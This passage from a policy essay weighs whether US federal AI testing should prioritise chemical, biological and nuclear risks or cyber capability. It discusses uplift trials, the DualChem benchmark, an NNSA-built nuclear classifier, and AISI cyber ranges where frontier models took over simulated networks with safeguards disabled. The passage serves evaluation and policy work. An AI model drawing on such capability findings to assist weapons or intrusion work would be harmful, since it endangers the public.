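A severity ranking also can't replace a list of red-teaming areas. Three of the study's top five risks are competition between developers, the concentration of power and false information. The first two are mainly features of markets and politics, and probing a model will not remove them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or how tractable each risk was, so they did not directly estimate *a* in the formula. The drop between their two scenarios only hints at it because, as they note, risks that start higher have further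 to fall.

A federal agency would need its own panel, with narrower questions. The panel would have to consider biological weapons and cyberattacks separately, and estimate both how likely each harm is and how much of it testing could avert. Experienced forecasters should serve on the panel alongside weapons specialists who have access to classified threat information. The agency should record the panelists' estimated ranges and reasons so that the next panel can see which assumptions were wrong.

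## The case for putting chemical, biological and nuclear weapons first

People who would put chemical, biological and nuclear weapons first point to the harm that could follow if testing misses a danger. Once released, a contagious pathogen keeps spreading even if testers later discover what they missed, and a single attack could kill more people than all cyberattacks so far combined. They also argue that companies can't do this testing alone, because much of the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is classified.

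Supporters can argue for putting these weapons first even if they think an attack is unlikely. In the previous section's invented budget, biology got the most testing time at a yearly probability of one in 200. Their case does depend on AI models adding something to what an attacker could manage without them, and most of the evidence and disagreement is about whether they do.

### The Action Plan and the senators' framework

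The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that CAISI lead tests of frontier AI systems for national security risks, working with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyber operations and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also asks federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers for this work.

A separate passage of the plan covers biosecurity, much of it unrelated to AI models. It would require institutions that take federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both orders and customers, and it proposes a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. For AI, it recommends that CAISI, the security agencies and research institutions build national security evaluations and keep them up to date. Model testing is evidently meant to be one layer of defence, with controls on materials as another.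 The government has since acted on materials. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a *Science* report on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts.

Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King had set out a stricter version of the same priorities in April 2024. Their framework covered only extreme biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. It applied to models that were trained with at least 10^26 computing operations and were either general-purpose or meant for fields such as bioengineering. Developers of these models would have needed a licence before releasing them, with conditions that depended on the risk. The senators left open whether an existing department, a new agency or an interagency body should run the system.

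In December 2024, the four and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later, and Romney left the Senate at the same time.

The plan and the framework both list weapons alongside cyber, without ranking weapons higher, and leave out nearly every other risk. They therefore support a short list that includes weapons more clearly than they support putting weapons first. The plan does give biology its own passage, which is perhaps the closest either document comes to a ranking.

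### How far information is the obstacle

An AI model mainly supplies information. How much that helps an attacker depends on the other obstacles the attacker faces, which differ among the four kinds of CBRN weapon.

Building a nuclear weapon takes much more than knowledge. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires an industrial programme that even states struggle to pay for and hide. Even perfect instructions would not get a private group past that barrier. AI help would more plausibly benefit a government that already has the material or is close to having it. The case for federal testing is still strong, but it rests on the secrecy of the correct answers.

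**Radiological** weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, are the weakest of the four cases for concentrated model testing. They are simple enough that a model has little to explain. The hard part is obtaining a strong source, which hospitals and industrial firms keep under licence. The likely result is contamination and panic, with far fewer deaths than the other three types could cause.

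Much of the science behind **chemical** weapons has been in print for decades. The remaining obstacles are obtaining controlled ingredients, producing the agent safely, and delivering it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained chemists, released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed fewer than twenty people, far fewer than it might have. An AI model that could diagnose a failed step might have helped such a group. Chemical agents do not reproduce, though, which limits the harm from one attack.

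Knowledge and skill are the largest part of the obstacle to **biological** weapons. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, recipes for biological agents are widely available and some of the equipment costs a few hundred dollars, but beginners can't work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time. Some of that ability is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and find hard to write down. The central question about biological uplift is whether a model can supply this knowledge or make up for its absence.

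An agency that funds "CBRN" as a single budget line therefore combines risks with different needs. Biology mainly needs research on uplift. Nuclear testing needs clearances, and a fairly small programme might be enough. Radiological risk could reasonably get very little funding.

### Testing without making anything

Testers can learn a lot about these risks without producing a dangerous substance or writing down a recipe for one. They use three main methods, which differ in cost and in how close they come to measuring uplift.

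In expert questioning, a specialist works through the stages of a hypothetical plan with the model and judges whether each answer is correct, whether it goes beyond what a library would give, and whether it would have saved a competent person a month. The specialist records these judgements, and the details can stay inside a secure room. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI testing institutes, uses the term "expert capability assessment" for work that relies on specialists to decide whether an AI system performs at a professional level. An expert can follow up a suspicious answer, which no fixed test can do. But two experts may disagree about the same transcript, and a session is hard to repeat on a later model.

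Testers can repeat a benchmark on every model, asking the same questions and comparing the scores. The questions can cover harmless topics related to the dangerous one, such as troubleshooting in ordinary virology.

The government chose chemistry as the subject of the first benchmark from CAISI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds evaluation tools. Scale published the benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, specialists compiled 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. DualChem uses realistic questions that either an honest chemist or a dangerous one might ask, whereas earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests.

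Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were typically about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent. Their ratings of how serious a question was differed a good deal from the experts'. The models usually answered questions even when they had identified a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

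Most people who ask about chemical synthesis have ordinary reasons, so answering most ambiguous questions is not a fault in itself. The missing relationship between risk and refusal is more worrying, because it suggests that the safeguards are not responding to the risk they are meant to detect. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because an answer that is right two times in three could save a chemist days or get a beginner hurt. Sehwag says the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get, but the published scores measure models' answers and don't compare people who have the model with people who don't. DualChem is therefore evidence about capability and safeguards, and only indirectly about uplift. Scale also reported the results on its own product, and it hopes to build similar tests for other parts of the government.

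The questions have stayed private so that developers cannot train on them, even by accident, which matters because benchmarks become less informative over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed test results for RAND using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of whoever answers it. They found that many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer give testers new information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real-world risk. An average score can hide this because it gives uninformative questions as much weight as informative ones.

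*SciHazard* (2026), which introduces its own benchmark covering 12 disciplines, criticizes existing tests for mostly checking whether a model can recall hazardous facts. Someone planning an attack needs usable help with a whole sequence of tasks, and a high recall score may be weak evidence that a model can provide it.

The third method is the human uplift study, a controlled trial that compares people working with and without the AI system. It measures how much the system helps them, which the weapons-first argument depends on. It is also by far the slowest and most expensive of the three methods.

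### How nuclear secrets became a safeguard

Federal knowledge about weapons is most useful when a company can act on it. In the best-known example, the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the collaboration had produced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from ordinary ones about power stations, medicine or arms control.

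The NNSA could not give weapons secrets to a company, and Anthropic did not want to pass its customers' conversations to the government. So the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on a few hundred artificial prompts, and the NNSA's specialists checked whether the results made sense. Anthropic then used the classifier on live traffic.

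Anthropic reported that the classifier was about 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests, catching nearly 95 per cent of the worrying prompts and raising no false alarms on the harmless ones. This is a good start, but a few hundred prompts are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 1 per cent. Even that rate would matter in ordinary use, where almost every conversation about nuclear subjects is innocent. If 10 million conversations included 100 worrying ones, a classifier that caught 95 of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce about a thousand false alarms for each real one. Anthropic needs a second stage of review to sort them, and it has described using one.

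The classifier also doesn't measure how capable Claude is on nuclear questions, and that knowledge remains with the government. It does show that a federal agency can improve a commercial safeguard without publishing its secrets or gaining any power over the developer. No university could have written the list of warning signs with the same confidence. The claim that developers can't test alone is therefore close to literally true for nuclear weapons.

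This is only partly true for biology. Pathogen research is mostly open science, and private organisations carried out the largest public experiment on biological uplift without a government laboratory. Classified threat information would help an agency decide which actors and agents to worry about, but it is less obviously necessary for testing whether a beginner with a chatbot can grow cells.

### The trial with 153 novices

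*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran it in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and about four in five were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers were off.

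Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with was harmless. The organisers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and included irrelevant materials in the inventory so that participants had to pick the right ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

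The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so, which means the models made no detectable difference.

Nine successes in total are very few to draw conclusions from. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the tasks proved much harder. They calculate that, with success so rare, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

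The other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the work into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. It estimates that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. This analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome because they chose it afterwards. Still, the upper end of the interval makes an uplift of five or ten times look very unlikely for these models and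 these users.

| Outcome in the trial | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, pooled estimate made afterwards | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The trial was easier than a real attempt because nobody had to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and participants did the tasks separately without joining them into one project. However, the AI group probably did worse than it could have, because participants had only four hours of training in using the models and 40 per cent of the group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but, according to Hong and colleagues, had no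 authority over the design.

### Is the uplift too small to matter?

Critics of a weapons-first list can cite this trial, the best experiment available. It found no significant uplift on its main outcome, in conditions that included free access to a working laboratory. An agency with few testers could fairly ask why it should assign most of them to a danger that the trial barely detected.

The trial tested old models on beginners, as people usually point out in reply. These two limitations need to be considered separately because they lead to different predictions.

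Newer models could make a large difference if the old ones failed to help because they gave bad advice. But a model that knows more biology would not help beginners much if the main barrier is hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that people needed to watch someone do the work.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a paper from RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. They report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and the wrong method for a central task. A 2026 model recommended the right materials and method. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, had already told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked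 plausible but were wrong".

This is good evidence that bad advice was part of the barrier in 2025, and that this part has shrunk. It doesn't show how much of the barrier is left, because people still have to carry out correct advice properly in the lab, and only another trial with human participants can measure how well they do that.

Some evidence from late 2026 points the other way. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The agents were good at interpreting past experiments and poor at choosing the next one, though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. The test is small, and each agent tried each task once. The company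 that made the test graded the answers against what the laboratory actually did, which may not have been the only sensible choice. Still, the result fits the worry about troubleshooting, since a model that needs a hint is more useful to someone who knows which hint to give.

That bears on the second half of the reply, about beginners. Results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, give an idea of how much of a model's knowledge a user can fail to draw out. Hindustan Times reports that leading human experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test and that recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Novices with AI help scored only 28 per cent. These figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is rough, but the novices seem to have got less than half of what the models could have given them. Hong and colleagues suggest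 this is because beginners can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and don't know what to ask next.

If people with some training can do both, the novice trial understates the uplift for a biology graduate or a small expert team. Agencies may need to worry about these people most, and a threat model limited to lone amateurs would leave them out. There are fewer of them than novices, and they could already do more without AI.

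Anthropic's assessments have moved in this direction. The company uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It has applied stronger safeguards against help with known weapons since May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with a basic scientific education. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

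Those two statements can both be true, since significant help to a capable group is not the same as help in creating the kind of novel weapon CB-2 describes. But the line between them is a matter of judgement, and the company that draws it also wants to sell the model. This gives the weapons-first camp a good argument for federal testers who can look at the same evidence and disagree.

Supporters can also answer the objection without appealing to newer models. They can argue that an uplift of 1.4 matters because the loss from an attack could be enormous. If an attacker's chance of success rises from 5 to 7 per cent, the expected loss also rises by 40 per cent. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument is less persuasive because the interval around 1.4 includes 1 and nobody knows the starting probability for a real attack. At present the trial supports keeping biology on the list and testing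 it seriously, but it does not show that biology deserves more testers than everything else.

### What a decisive trial would look like

The government has begun to work on the measurement problem. Its earlier draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covered tests that run without human participants. On 24 November 2026 CAISI, under its new name, asked for public comment on Special Publication 2400-801, a first draft about uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced the draft, uses "SI" for super intelligence. Comments are due by 22 February 2027, so any federal standard for uplift studies is still some way off.

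Researchers outside government have gone into more detail. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) borrows a social science framework with four requirements for an experiment: the statistics must support the conclusion, the AI system must be what caused the difference, the tasks must measure what the researchers say they measure, and the result must hold outside the laboratory. The paper adds a fifth requirement, that others can inspect and repeat the work.

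The novice trial did well on the second of these and had most trouble with the first. A successor would need many more people or an outcome that more of them reach. If 6.6 per cent of the control group succeeded, as in 2025, and AI access doubled that rate, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. That trial would be more than four times the size of the original. If they chose an intermediate milestone that 30 per cent of the control group reach, about 40 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling. Designers therefore have a strong reason to count progress through the steps as a main outcome from the start, provided they can show that it predicts final success.

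A trial to settle the argument about old models would compare a group using the 2025 models with a group using current ones. Otherwise, a better result might be due to different participants or a better-organised laboratory. The trial would also recruit some people with a year or two of biology training, teach everyone to use the models well, and switch the safeguards off. Joining the tasks into one project would show whether small gains at each step add up or people still get stuck at the same place.

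The organisers should also write down beforehand what result would change the testing budget. An agency might decide to keep biology first if the trial shows at least a doubling of success among trained users, and to move it down if the trial can rule out a doubling. Without such a rule, both camps will probably read an ambiguous result as support for what they already thought.

Speed is a harder problem. The 2025 trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results came out about six months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 while participants were still working, and the organisers added it to the trial. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies and describes partial remedies, including shared libraries of standard tasks and testing set-ups that keep a record of each version. With these, a laboratory could repeat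 a known trial on each new generation of models instead of designing one from scratch.

Each round of such a programme would teach more people to handle viruses, which is a risk even if the viruses are harmless. As in the 2025 trial, the organisers would need to screen participants and decide how much to publish. The programme would also cost far more than another benchmark. An agency that is serious about putting biological weapons first would need to fund this kind of trial, because cheaper tests cannot show whether the models are helping anyone.

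## The case for putting cyber capability first

Cyber tests avoid most of the problems that make biology trials slow. An agency can run the same test on each new model in a few days, without volunteers or a laboratory, and the result is usually clear because the model either reached its goal or didn't. People who would put cyber first also argue that models' cyber capability is improving faster than any other dangerous capability, that attackers are already using AI, and that defenders can use what testers find to fix their systems.

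People can argue for putting cyber first without claiming that a cyberattack would be worse than an engineered pandemic. In the hypothetical budget earlier, cyber got the largest share of testing time once the yearly chance of the biological harm fell below 0.003. Someone who thinks the chance is that low, or that testing can avert more of the damage from hacking than from pathogens, can justify that priority on cost-benefit grounds.

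The Trump administration has gone furthest in acting on this view. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, creates a federal review of unreleased models. Under its text, a model qualifies for that review only on the basis of its cyber capability.

### How quickly models are improving

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's counterpart to CAISI. Some of its tests are tasks that each check one skill. AISI summarises the results as a time horizon, which CyberScoop describes as a measure of how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a one-hour horizon at 80 per cent reliability completes about four in five tasks that take an expert an hour.

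In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by almost six in a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they represent a new, faster trend, which is sensible caution with only two models.

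AISI also builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can plan and finish a long attack without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview, including on a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before.

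| AISI range | What it simulates | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended company network, 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Same | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
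| Zero Energy | Same | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are too few to rank the two models on The Last Ones, since the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. It matters more that no model had finished the range before April.

AISI said in the spring that its results did not show how models would fare against defended business networks. The Zero Energy range partly addresses this gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) explains that the network has stronger security controls and that its builders did not deliberately include a route in. The models had to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which suggests that its true success rate on this range is at least 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

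Headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, but the median is a fairer figure. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which makes the newer model nearly three times as fast.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. The range's software lacked the latest updates, and AISI had turned off one built-in protection that clashed with the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

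A real network might be easier or harder to attack than the simulated one. Many companies have old equipment that nobody maintains, but some have security staff who would notice an intruder. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

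OpenAI had already classed one of these models, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" in September 2026, the top level of its scale for cyber risk. It was the first model to reach that level, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. A company's rating of its own product deserves some suspicion, because a "Critical" label is also advertising for the model's power. The Zero Energy result gives the rating some outside support, although AISI was not applying OpenAI's scale.

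This evidence does not quite establish that cyber capability is rising fastest. AISI also reports that frontier models have "far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology" on its question-and-answer tests, where human experts score 38 per cent. The cyber results are time horizons in hours and the biology results are percentages of correct answers, so their growth rates cannot be compared directly. The cyber results do come closer to the harm itself, because a model that takes over a realistic simulated network has done most of what an attacker would want, while answering questions about viruses does not involve growing one.

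### What cheap tests can settle

An agency can compare this month's models with last month's on cyber capability, but mostly can't do so for biology. A dozen runs on Zero Energy would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, whereas the trial of biology novices took months and gave an ambiguous result.

US testers can also publish some of this work. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares, with confidence intervals, how often Kimi K3 and other models turned known software flaws into working attacks on a benchmark.

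The low cost of a run doesn't include the work of building the test. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. Once a model solves a range twelve times out of twelve, the success rate can't show whether the next model is better, although testers can still compare speed and cost. Repeated measurement therefore requires harder tests, and few people can build them.

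Fast tests are a good reason to run cyber tests early and on every model, but they don't by themselves justify giving cyber most of the staff. Suppose the testers in the earlier budget example find cyber problems twice as fast as biological ones, so that k is 0.1 for cyber and still 0.05 for biology. The total loss avoided rises from 1.25 units to 1.38, but cyber's best share of the 60 weeks falls from about 25 to about 21, because the cyber team gets through most of its work sooner.

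### Attacks now, and repairs

Advocates of putting cyber first can point to recent attacks, while advocates of a weapons-first list have to argue from one that hasn't happened. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget identifies the British victim as the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days.

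These cases make an estimate of the likelihood of cyber harm much easier to defend than any estimate for a pandemic. They provide less evidence about uplift, because "AI-assisted" could mean that a model ran the intrusion or that it edited an email. An agency would want to know which before using the cases to set a budget.

The best argument for putting cyber first is probably that testing helps defence. When a test finds a software flaw, engineers can fix it, and the software company can send the repair to millions of machines within days. Nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly. In April, Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations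 with Frontier AI* describes how AISI used frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems.

In a more recent example, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA still told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption at once. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* adds that the significance of the discoveries is unclear and that an official declined to name the companies. Even so, the government learned of a weakness and could warn those who needed to act, as supporters of cyber testing hope it will.

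Organisations can't always fix vulnerabilities as fast as testers find them. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", and taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them properly. A small water company with two IT staff will struggle to do either. If testing outpaces repairs, the findings become a list of unfixed flaws that an attacker would want to steal. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern that gathering model details and threat data in federal systems would make those systems a target.

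Section 2 of Order 14409 is meant to address repair. It directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and set priorities for distributing patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These provisions are sensible, but the order adds no money for them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

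### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order covers the review of unreleased models. The Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department) and CISA (acting for Homeland Security) had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the review. They had to consult several officials, including the director of NIST.

1. The agencies develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
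2. They set a threshold on that benchmark, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model is over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others as appropriate.
4. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets.
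5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A final clause rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

Classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect, as Hickok explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026). The NSA's double role is more controversial. The agency helps set the standard and its director then applies it, an arrangement that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises.

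The 30 days in step 4 end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies. The public release may come later, and the order sets no length for the period between the two releases. It also includes no step for responding to alarming test results. The developer can change the model or delay its release, but nothing in section 3 requires it to.

The Treasury is a surprising member of the group. Memorandum 25 made Commerce responsible for unclassified cyber testing and contact with the companies. Order 14409 names the Treasury first among the lead agencies and reduces Commerce, acting through NIST, to a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first for the benchmark and the Treasury first for the voluntary framework. The order gives no reason for the Treasury's role. Putting the Treasury near the source of new findings makes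 some sense, because banks are obvious targets and the Treasury also runs the clearinghouse. But the Treasury has no record of testing AI models comparable to CAISI's.

An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump walked away from that draft in May, and that an even earlier one would have made the process mandatory. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* refers to internal disagreements over timing. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, calls the cut "probably a good change", because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. At the 4.7-month doubling time in AISI's February trend, the cyber time horizon grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and about 55 per cent in 90, so a model held for three months might be well behind by the time its first partners got it.

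### The framework of August 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that a White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline. The government had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so outsiders know it mainly through unnamed people who attended briefings.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the most detailed account, reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, developers would store the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several administration officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge. Officials also encouraged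 companies to submit models close to their final form.

That last request involves a trade-off. Tests on a nearly finished model apply to the product customers will get, but the developer has less time to retrain it if the results are bad.

Order 14409 ties the threshold to cyber capability, but the reported definition refers to "national security risks", which could include biological weapons. The agencies may have widened the test, which would make the scheme broader than it looks, or they may simply have worded the definition loosely. One participant told Axios in September that it amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

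### A model that is dangerous in biology

The order's most obvious weakness is that the review doesn't cover a model that is dangerous only in biology. Such a model is plausible, since models already beat human experts on AISI's biology questions.

A model that is dangerous in biology but weak at hacking may be less common than it sounds, because general-purpose models tend to improve at many subjects together. A chatbot with alarming biology skills will probably be good at hacking too, in which case the NSA will get access to it. But the order doesn't provide a biology test for the NSA to run, and a specialised model trained only on genetic sequences might have no cyber ability.

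Supporters reply that Order 14409 doesn't have to cover everything, because CAISI can test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with developers. They can also argue that a narrow test is more likely to happen on time. Memorandum 25 spread its instructions across many subjects and agencies, whereas the cyber review has named leads, a deadline and one official who makes the decision.

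This is a fair defence of the order, and it works reasonably well for biology and chemistry as long as CAISI has the staff. It works less well for nuclear risk, because the published instruction to test models for it lapsed with Memorandum 25. A high cyber score makes a model "covered" and starts a defined process, but no public document sets a threshold for biology or gives CAISI a set period to examine a model that exceeds it. Putting cyber first is much easier to justify if the other areas get their own process.

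### Who can stay outside

In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

American developers of the most capable models probably won't decline, given that in June the government restricted a model Anthropic had already released. The suspension that the Congressional Research Service mentions appears to concern Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 16 June the Brennan Center (2026) described the previous week's "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using the model. The two accounts differ in scope, since the Congressional Research Service refers to suspending access and the Brennan Center refers to excluding foreign users.

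Ten days later, OpenAI confirmed it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Both episodes came before the framework was due.

A company that has watched this is likely to cooperate. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". This pressure closes part of the gap, but a developer that expects an alarming test result to lead to an improvised ban has a reason to show officials as little as it can.

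The larger gap is open-weight models. According to Axios, the framework excludes them and explicitly does not restrict them after release. Many of the best are Chinese. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a person familiar with the talks said that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which China doesn't care about.

AISI found that an open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for models from early and mid-2025. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between about January and April 2027, and anyone could then run it without safeguards.

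This weakens the idea that a pre-release review keeps dangerous capabilities away from attackers. It supports a more modest case for putting cyber first, which is that the review gives defenders a few months' warning. The value of testing then depends heavily on the clearinghouse and on how fast hospitals, banks and utilities can patch.

### Whether 30 days is enough

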